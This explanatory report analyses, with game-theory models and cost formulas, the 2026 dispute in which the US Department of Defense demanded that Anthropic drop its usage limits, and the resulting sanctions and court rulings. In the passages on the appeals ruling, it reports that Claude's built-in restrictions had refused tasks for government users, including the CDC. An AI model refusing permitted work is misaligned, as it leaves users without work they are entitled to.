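# Stability of Joint Commitments Among Competing AI Firms Under Government Contracting Pressure

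## How the US government buys AI models, and the 2026 dispute over usage limits

A joint commitment among AI firms is a limit on the use of their models that several competitors promise to keep. They may sign an agreement, make matching public promises, or promise to keep the limit as long as their rivals do. The limit is usually a term that forbids certain uses of a supplier's model, called a usage limit. Firms call the usage limits they will not trade away "red lines". Joint commitments come under strain when the firms share a dominant buyer, a customer large or powerful enough to shape the terms on which all of them sell. Economists have studied the general problem in their work on cartels, bargaining and coalitions, and it became a practical problem for AI firms in February 2026.

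That month the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, told the AI company Anthropic to drop the last two limits in its terms for military use of its model, Claude. Three competitors, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, already held contracts with the same department. If all four firms had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, go without the leading American models, or try to compel the suppliers. If even one capable supplier accepted the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could move its work there, and the firm that refused would bear the consequences alone. Each firm's best choice therefore depended on what it expected the other three to do.

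### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the contracts behind the dispute, awarding Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little prompting. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* identifies the awards as two-year Other Transaction Agreements. Such agreements are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules so that the department can commission prototypes quickly.

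A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and actual payments can fall far below it. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four firms were to compete for task orders under the awards, so a firm that won few orders would earn little. The department has disclosed less about payments than about ceilings. When it announced further AI deals in May 2026, it did not say how much it was paying each company, the Miami Herald reported. Even the full $200 million would have been small relative to Anthropic's expected revenue for the year, which Kahn (2026) put at $18 billion or more in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*.

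The work went well beyond supplying software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four firms agreed to brief officials on coming models, comment on the department's AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own products and join tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and data for testing their models. Later amendments added deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out. When the Pentagon later quarrelled with one supplier, it therefore entered the bargaining with three possible replacements that had already been under contract for months and were learning what it needed.

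Most military users get AI models through an intermediary platform rather than directly from the maker. CDAO listed several, including an Army workspace built on the Ask Sage platform, the department's Advana data platform, and Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir supplies. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used "Claude Gov", a version for national-security customers, also through partner companies' platforms. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in Anthropic's suit against the department. Much of the order sets out uncontested facts, which makes it an unusually good record of the dispute.

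Resale complicates usage limits because the military customer is bound by Anthropic's usage policy through the partner companies that accept it. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy, since it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". By January 2026, the policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

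To do classified work, a firm also needs a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting, and approval for its model on the networks where it will run. The Pentagon grades networks by "Impact Level". In June 2025, Claude gained approval for Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified but controlled material; the classified networks are at Levels 6 and 7. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that Claude was the first model to enter the military's most sensitive work. Anthropic therefore entered the dispute with a lead that its rivals would need time to close. The Pentagon's outside option (what it would get if the talks failed) was weak in the short run and grew stronger with every rival it cleared.

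### The dispute, move by move

In autumn 2025, the two sides were discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. During those talks, officials told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, only the law limits what the customer may do, even if the supplier's own policy is stricter. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. According to the district court, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft language about those two from 4 December.

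On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand department policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This probably made compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would now have departed from a rule meant for all suppliers, and the others could have asked for the same exception.

xAI was the first rival to accept. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a report of 23 February that the firm had reached a deal for classified systems, and Axios confirmed that xAI had agreed to the all-lawful-uses standard. Its model, Grok, did not yet count as a wholesale alternative to Claude, Axios added. The Pentagon could point to a competitor that had said yes, but it could not yet replace Anthropic with that competitor.

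Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from covered procurement on national-security grounds, and would cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, Hegseth warned, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government compel supply, and take Claude without the limits.

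Those two threats are hard to reconcile as judgements about Claude, since one implies that the model is dangerous and the other that it is necessary. They were compatible as bargaining moves because both made refusal less attractive, the first by adding to the consequences of refusing and the second by making refusal pointless.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo that Axios obtained. He called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and listed OpenAI's own red lines: no mass surveillance, no autonomous lethal weapons, and humans in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions. He also wrote that OpenAI would see whether it could reach its own deal for classified work. The company would ask for a contract covering every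 use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic the same day.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Late that evening, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified systems. Kahn reported that Altman said the deal contained the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, although OpenAI had also agreed to allow use for "any lawful purpose". Altman asked the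 department to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

Talks with Anthropic continued for several days after the announcement. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the letter notifying it of the designation that day, and no deal followed. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

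Google's acceptance is harder to date. The Intercept says the follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI came "quickly" after the break. The clearest official record is the War Department's 1 May 2026 notice, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which names eight suppliers for Level 6 and 7 networks: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All would deploy their products "for lawful operational use". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement that morning named seven firms and that Oracle was added hours later. The list overstates how many substitutes for Claude the Pentagon had acquired. Several of the eight are mainly cloud or chip companies, Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, and a Pentagon official told reporters that some of the deals still awaited formal contracts. Warren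 cites a press report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to yield.

The Pentagon continued to replace Claude. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government did not break with Anthropic as completely. After the company announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work in April, White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration "not entirely aligned" on the company.

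The courts have also divided. In August, the California court set aside a designation under one statute. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under another. The appeals court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a petition of 13 October for a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case. The petition was still undecided at the start of December 2026, according to the latest reports. Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon work while its main rivals supplied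 the classified networks.

### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon's central objection was about who controls military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine what the armed forces do. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same argument more calmly in a post quoted by MeriTalk. He said that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department. This is a serious democratic argument, because commanders answer to an elected president, whereas a supplier's chief executive answers to a board.

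Officials also held that the law already covered Anthropic's worries. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A standing department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On this view, a private limit adds no protection and gives the company a say in interpreting phrases like "mass surveillance", which it might read differently from the government's lawyers.

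A more practical worry was that a commander might have to wait for a vendor's permission in the middle of an operation, which would make the tool undependable even if the vendor always said yes. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a particular operation. But the evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions is thin. The district court found nothing in the record showing that the company sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

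The department's formal justification went further. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". This argument fared badly in the California case, where Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has it, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left a claim about trust, namely that a company with strong views on military AI might quietly build them into a model before delivery. This is hard to disprove, but it applies to any supplier with views of its own, including one that accepts all of the Pentagon's terms.

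Michael also gave dependence on one supplier as a reason, telling reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model when the lead in AI changes from month to month. In May he had told CNBC that relying on one company would be irresponsible, The Commercial Dispatch reported. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but it does not explain why all of them must drop their limits, unless the department also wants to be able to move any task to any model without checking each supplier's terms. Thayer (2026) came close to that position from outside government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a "mission-critical" vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

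Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. In his emails to Michael, Amodei wrote that the company's training and testing did not show that Claude was safe for either use. The model could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and a mistake could kill people. For surveillance, one worry was that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said both limits reflected a manufacturer's knowledge of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and denied that the company was second-guessing how the department conducted operations.

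The surveillance limit also rested on a legal argument. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" when a government watches its own citizens, and that current statutes were not drafted with that change in mind. Warren notes, for example, that the department regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. These records are scattered and laborious to sift by hand, but a capable model could link and search them at a scale that legislators never had to consider. An all-lawful-uses clause would permit whatever they had failed to forbid. The legal gap is clearer for autonomous weapons because, as Warren also notes, no statute prohibits them.

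Both limits rested on a political conviction. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and Anthropic told the department that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Amodei was also repeatedly deferential to the department. He wrote on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

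Neither side said it wanted either use in the near term. They disagreed about who could later decide to allow them. The Pentagon can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons, but it cannot revise a contract without the supplier's consent. That was the whole reason Anthropic wanted a contractual limit and the Pentagon objected to one. Both positions have a weakness. Anthropic's limit depended on the honesty of a customer whose conduct the company could not observe, so it gave less protection than the phrase "red line" suggests. The Pentagon could have kept full control of its operations by buying elsewhere, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, so a designation that affected the company's other business needed a separate justification.

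### Equilibrium, defection and the forms of a joint commitment

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, offers some exact terms for the position the four firms were in. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each firm, such that no firm would do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Write *s<sub>i</sub>* for firm *i*'s choice, *s<sub>−i</sub>* for the choices of all the others, and *u<sub>i</sub>* for what firm *i* gets out of the result. The choices marked with a star form an equilibrium if, for every firm *i* and every alternative *s<sub>i</sub>*,

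*u<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>\**, *s<sub>−i</sub>\**) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>−i</sub>\**).

The payoff *u<sub>i</sub>* covers everything the firm cares about, including profit and possibly its standing with its own engineers or its wish for the limit to remain in place.

An example with invented numbers shows how the definition works. Two firms, A and B, each either refuse or accept the buyer's terms. If both refuse, the buyer gives in, and each firm gets the contract with the limit intact. If only one accepts, it gets all the work and the other suffers a penalty. If both accept, they share the work and lose the limit. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

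| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **A accepts** | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

Joint refusal is not an equilibrium, because either firm can raise its payoff from 4 to 6 by accepting. Joint acceptance is an equilibrium, because a firm that switched to refusing would drop from 2 to −2. Choosing separately, the firms therefore end up with 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would get from joint refusal. If accepting alone were worth only 3, perhaps because customers and staff held it against the firm, joint refusal would also be an equilibrium, and the outcome would depend on what each firm expected the other to do. The real payoffs of February 2026 are not public, so which version was closer to the truth is a matter of judgement.

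A firm defects when it is party to a joint commitment and accepts terms that actually break it while the other parties keep it.

A commitment is stable if no member gains by leaving, given how the other members and the buyer will respond. This is a harder test than equilibrium, which holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. In the second version of the example, accepting alone is worth 3 and joint refusal holds. But the buyer can respond to the refusal by privately improving its offer to Firm A until accepting alone is worth 5. Firm A then prefers to accept, and the commitment fails even though it passed the equilibrium test. The other firms' responses can instead help keep the commitment in place, if a firm that leaves expects them to retaliate.

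Competing firms can take on a shared limit in three ways. They can make an explicit agreement, promising one another to keep the limit, so a firm that drops it breaks its word to the rest. They can make matching unilateral promises, where each firm announces the same limit on its own behalf and can reinterpret or withdraw it without breaching any agreement with its competitors. Or they can make conditional promises, where a firm commits to keep the limit only if named rivals, or enough of them, keep it too. A conditional promise spares a firm from being a lone holdout, meaning one that refuses the buyer's terms while its rivals accept them or may do so, but a single departure can release everyone else.

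In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made matching promises, but only unilaterally, and the promises lasted about a day. Anthropic stated its two limits publicly on 26 February, and Altman claimed the same limits that evening in a memo to OpenAI's staff. No public record shows an agreement between the two companies, and neither made its position depend on the other's. Anthropic refused without waiting to learn what its competitors would do, and OpenAI declared the limits while seeking its own contract. Their positions also differed more than the shared phrase "red lines" implied. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions written into the contract on top of the law, whereas Altman proposed to exclude uses that were already unlawful or that did not suit a cloud deployment.

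xAI's acceptance was therefore no defection. The firm had joined no commitment that it could break, although its deal did give the Pentagon a precedent to hold up to the others. Google's employees had asked their executives to resist, but Axios was still treating a stand by Google itself as a possibility on the eve of the deadline. OpenAI is the difficult case. If its contract preserves the limits, as Altman maintains, then it found another way to keep them. If the contract does not, OpenAI defected within a day of Altman's memo. Amodei took the second view and told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". The closest anyone came to a common position was Altman's request that the department offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and he made it when OpenAI already had its deal. Under a conditional promise the order would have been the reverse, with OpenAI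 withholding its signature until Anthropic had the same offer.

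## What a firm loses and gains by refusing alone

A firm that turns down the government's terms while its rivals accept them loses a contract. It also keeps a limit it cares about, may attract some customers and recruits, and risks punishment that reaches the rest of its business. Its net gain from refusing alone, compared with accepting, is

*V* + *R* − *M* − *A* − *pF*.

Here *V* is the value the firm puts on the limit, and *R* is what it earns from the customers and staff it attracts by refusing. *M* is the margin on the lost contract (revenue less the cost of doing the work). *A* is the advantage rivals gain by taking the firm's place. *F* is the cost of any sanctions beyond the contract, such as an order telling other companies to stop dealing with the firm, and *p* is the probability that the government imposes them. *V*, *R*, *M*, *A* and *F* are in dollars, and the firm gains by refusing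 if the total is above zero.

The formula simplifies in two ways. It treats a 10% chance of losing $2 billion as a cost of $200 million, but a company that is about to raise money may consider that risk worse than a certain loss of $200 million. The formula should also include only the part of *p* that the refusal causes, because a government that distrusts a supplier may punish it even if it signs. In the California case, the Pentagon told the court it was concerned that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions simply by accepting the terms on the last day. If she was right, refusing that day cost the company less than the sanctions did.

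### What the limit and the goodwill are worth

Anthropic's behaviour gives a rough idea of *V*. The company gave up most of the restrictions the Pentagon objected to, so it presumably valued those less than what it stood to lose by keeping them. It kept two even after Hegseth had told it what the sanctions would be. If its executives were weighing the limits against money, they must have put *V* + *R* for those two above their estimate of *M* + *A* + *pF*. But they may instead have treated the two limits as something they would not sell, in which case no realistic change in the other terms would have moved them. Anthropic was at least flexible about wording, since it was still exchanging drafts with the Pentagon on 4 March.

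For a firm that refuses alone, *V* combines the value of not taking part with the value of the use not happening at all. Only the second depends on what rivals do. If they accept unrestricted terms, the Pentagon can use another model for whatever Anthropic would not let it do with Claude.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would pay $50 million to stay out of a mass-surveillance programme and $400 million for the programme not to exist. If refusing alone lowers the chance of the programme by 5 percentage points, *V* is $50 million plus $20 million, or $70 million. If all the suppliers refuse and the programme becomes impossible, *V* is $450 million. A firm can therefore sincerely want a limit, and be willing to give up a lot of money for it if its rivals also refuse, yet find it too expensive to defend alone. Anthropic's worry about reliability belongs mostly to the first part of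 *V*, the value of staying out, because Anthropic would be responsible if Claude selected the wrong target, whatever other companies' models did.

*R* is harder to estimate. The refusal drew attention. Anthropic's post on X linking to Amodei's statement of 26 February had 16.7 million views and about 55,000 likes in the copy shown on 2 September by Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. App downloads and new sign-ups are more closely tied to revenue than views are, but a free download commits the user to nothing, and a large business choosing a model for thousands of employees brings in far more money than one person choosing a phone app.

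The gain in recruitment may have been worth more. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. In California, 38 people working in AI argued that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so goodwill among rivals' staff is valuable, though signing a brief is a much smaller step than changing employers.

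A firm earns *R* only if people hear about the refusal, but publicity may also raise *p*. Lin found that the private negotiations stayed respectful and that the government raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. When Hegseth and Trump announced the sanctions, they attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. Lin concluded that the company's public criticism had provoked the sanctions, and that the government had not shown it would have acted over the contract position alone. If she is right, a quiet refusal is safer but wins the firm less credit with customers and recruits.

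### The lost contract and the rivals' advantage

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, or roughly 0.6% of the $18 billion or more in revenue that Kahn reported for Anthropic in 2026. This overstates *M* for the agreement, because the ceiling is only a maximum and Anthropic would have spent part of any payment on doing the work. But Anthropic's defence business also includes a share of contractors' sales to the government of products with Claude built in, and it loses that share too if the Pentagon will not accept those products.

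*A* outlasts the contract. Before the Pentagon deploys a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test it, partly with prompts that imitate the work it will do. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback and requests. A replacement supplier now gets that feedback and learns what military users need, while those users build their routines around its model. By September, as the previous section described, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Even if Anthropic won every remaining court case, it could still have to persuade the Pentagon to move the work back.

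A better product reduces *A*. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model and later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national-security customers. White House officials were discussing collaboration within two months of the president's order. A firm that refuses keeps some of its bargaining power if nobody else can match its model, but its customer may have no reason to come back if the model is ordinary.

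### Sanctions beyond the contract

The announcements of 27 February went far beyond cancelling an agreement. Trump told federal agencies to drop Anthropic and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic, even on business unrelated to the military.

Agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform that same Friday, and the personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Energy Department's nuclear-security administration issued stop-work orders. Anthropic had signed an agreement only the previous August to supply all three branches of government, so it had good reason to expect this market to grow.

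Private customers also reacted. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that defence contractors reconsider their dealings with the company. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. All of this happened within a month, before any judge had ruled on whether the orders were lawful.

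A rough calculation shows how *pF* can outweigh *M*. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If *F* is $2 billion, the lowest amount that phrase allows, and *M* is the whole $200 million ceiling, *pF* exceeds *M* when *p* is above 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10%, assuming both kinds of revenue carry the same profit margin. With a loss of $4 billion, the threshold is 5%. In January 2026 a supplier might reasonably have put *p* below either threshold, since Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the designation as unprecedented. After Hegseth made the threat to Amodei in person on 24 February, an estimate that low would have been hard to defend.

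The government has other ways to hurt a supplier. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. Constantin does not connect the order to the Pentagon dispute, so the order is not evidence of a further sanction. But any firm that sells advanced models depends on such official decisions, and its executives will consider them when they estimate *F*.

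### What Anthropic feared and what followed

Anthropic's emergency motion of 11 March in the D.C. Circuit presented evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, could be cancelled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In a declaration later filed in California, the company said that if the full measures stood, it expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, as well as billions in total 2026 revenue. A company seeking an injunction has an incentive to describe the harm as large, but the estimate was sworn and the government did not rebut it.

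The measures against Anthropic were in full force for only 27 days. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and one of two legal designations. The government later argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, citing a rise in its valuation and reports from April and June of its growing revenue. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction. Since the injunction was blocking most of the sanctions at the time, the growth is very weak evidence of how the company would have done under them.

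Anthropic's revenue might also have grown faster without the sanctions. Demand for AI was rising quickly, Anthropic had a new model that governments wanted, and some customers may have come to it because of the refusal. Total revenue combines all of these effects, so it can rise even if *F* is large. Measuring the sanctions' cost would require comparing customers exposed to the Pentagon with similar customers who were not, and following both groups from before 27 February.

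More narrowly, the growth figures do show that a firm with a large commercial business can survive exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, at least for some months, even if the exclusion costs it a great deal. The second designation stayed in force throughout Anthropic's growth, because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it. In the passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges described the danger to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

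By autumn Anthropic was telling investors as well as judges about the danger. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company's prospectus warned of lost revenue, disruption and reputational damage from the government's actions and attitudes. On 26 October the company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a business must submit before selling shares to the public. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the filing lists the Pentagon among its risk factors, alongside Amodei's reputation and human extinction. Companies tend to list many risks in such filings because investors can sue over one that was left out. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered the threat material, but it does not estimate the size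 of the potential losses.

Anthropic has also said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reported in September. If so, the losses reached the scale the company had predicted, even though the courts blocked the widest measures after four weeks. This is possible because customers who leave may not return after a court ruling. But the figure is the company's own, given during a lawsuit, and should carry less weight than an audited breakdown.

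### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth made two designations on 3 March, each under a different law. Congress passed the first in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which other agencies can also use. The laws define a supply-chain risk similarly, but the differences in wording turned out to matter.

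| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered, besides sabotage and malicious functions | "otherwise subvert" a system | "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main power | Exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems | Bar agency contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for agency work |
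| Court that ruled | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review such actions |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Neither lets a cabinet secretary forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with a supplier. The government conceded in California that Hegseth's contractor ban had no statutory basis.

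Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for protected speech, and the Fifth by giving it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The designation also failed under § 3252 itself, which she read as aimed at covert acts such as sabotage by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

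The procedure was defective too. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while also negotiating the contract. Neither the record nor the letters to Congress included any discussion of milder measures.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly" free to choose its AI vendor and could end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his own authority. In the formula's terms, a firm that refuses still bears *M* and *A*, and her ruling protects it only from *F*.

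A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under § 4713. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority held that the statute does not require a bad motive and that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority said that to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it.

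The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from carrying out tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The majority reasoned that this history left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. It rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted over a contract term it thought essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. It rejected the due-process claim because the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision.

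This reasoning is quite persuasive about military reliability. If a model refuses a task during an operation, the soldiers using it are in the same trouble whether its maker acted from malice or conscience. Reuters quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail. On this view, elected officials and their appointees should decide how to balance that danger against the dangers of using AI with fewer limits.

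The factual basis is weaker. The best-documented refusal of government tasks involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Her description is accurate, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

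Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government". Her opinion read the rest of the definition in light of the words "sabotage" and "maliciously". She argued that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the law's history pointed to hostile states, not to a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

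Her main worry was that, as she understood the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable becomes a certain risk, not just a possible one. Her reading seems right, and this consequence is a serious problem for the ruling. An open restriction lets the buyer plan around it or buy elsewhere before an operation starts, which a hidden defect prevents. The majority's interpretation leaves little room for this difference.

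The two courts judged different actions, so both results can stand for now. The D.C. Circuit upheld exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain but did not revive the contractor ban or the government-wide order. However, the judges disagree outright about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government punished the firm for public criticism, while Katsas and Rao concluded that it excluded the firm for refusing a contract term.

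### What the next holdout faces

Lin's ruling reduces *F* for other suppliers thinking of refusing. If the government again told every contractor to cut ties with a company, the company could cite her decision and the government's concession. Her ruling probably also lowers *p* for such sweeping orders, since officials now know that a court may block them within weeks. The protection is incomplete because a district court's decision does not bind other judges. The government had also appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

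The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises *p* for the narrower sanction. Challenges under § 4713 can go only to that court, so its interpretation will apply to every future holdout unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Officials no longer need to show that a supplier intends harm, but they must still make the written findings. A firm whose limits exist only on paper could argue that Anthropic lost partly because it builds restrictions into the model. That argument is doubtful if Henderson has understood the majority correctly.

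Together, the rulings make the worst outcome less severe and a moderate one more likely, which can leave a holdout worse off on average. As an invented example, suppose that before the dispute a firm faced a 5% chance of losing $3 billion, an expected cost of $150 million. If it now faces a 40% chance of losing $500 million, the expected cost rises to $200 million. A smaller rise in *p* could reverse this result.

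The time a court case takes adds to the firm's losses. The § 4713 designation took effect in March. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reaffirmed it in early June and that Anthropic complained the government should have told it sooner. The judgment came at the end of September. Over those months Anthropic's rivals took over most of the classified work, so a holdout that eventually wins in court will already have incurred much of *A*.

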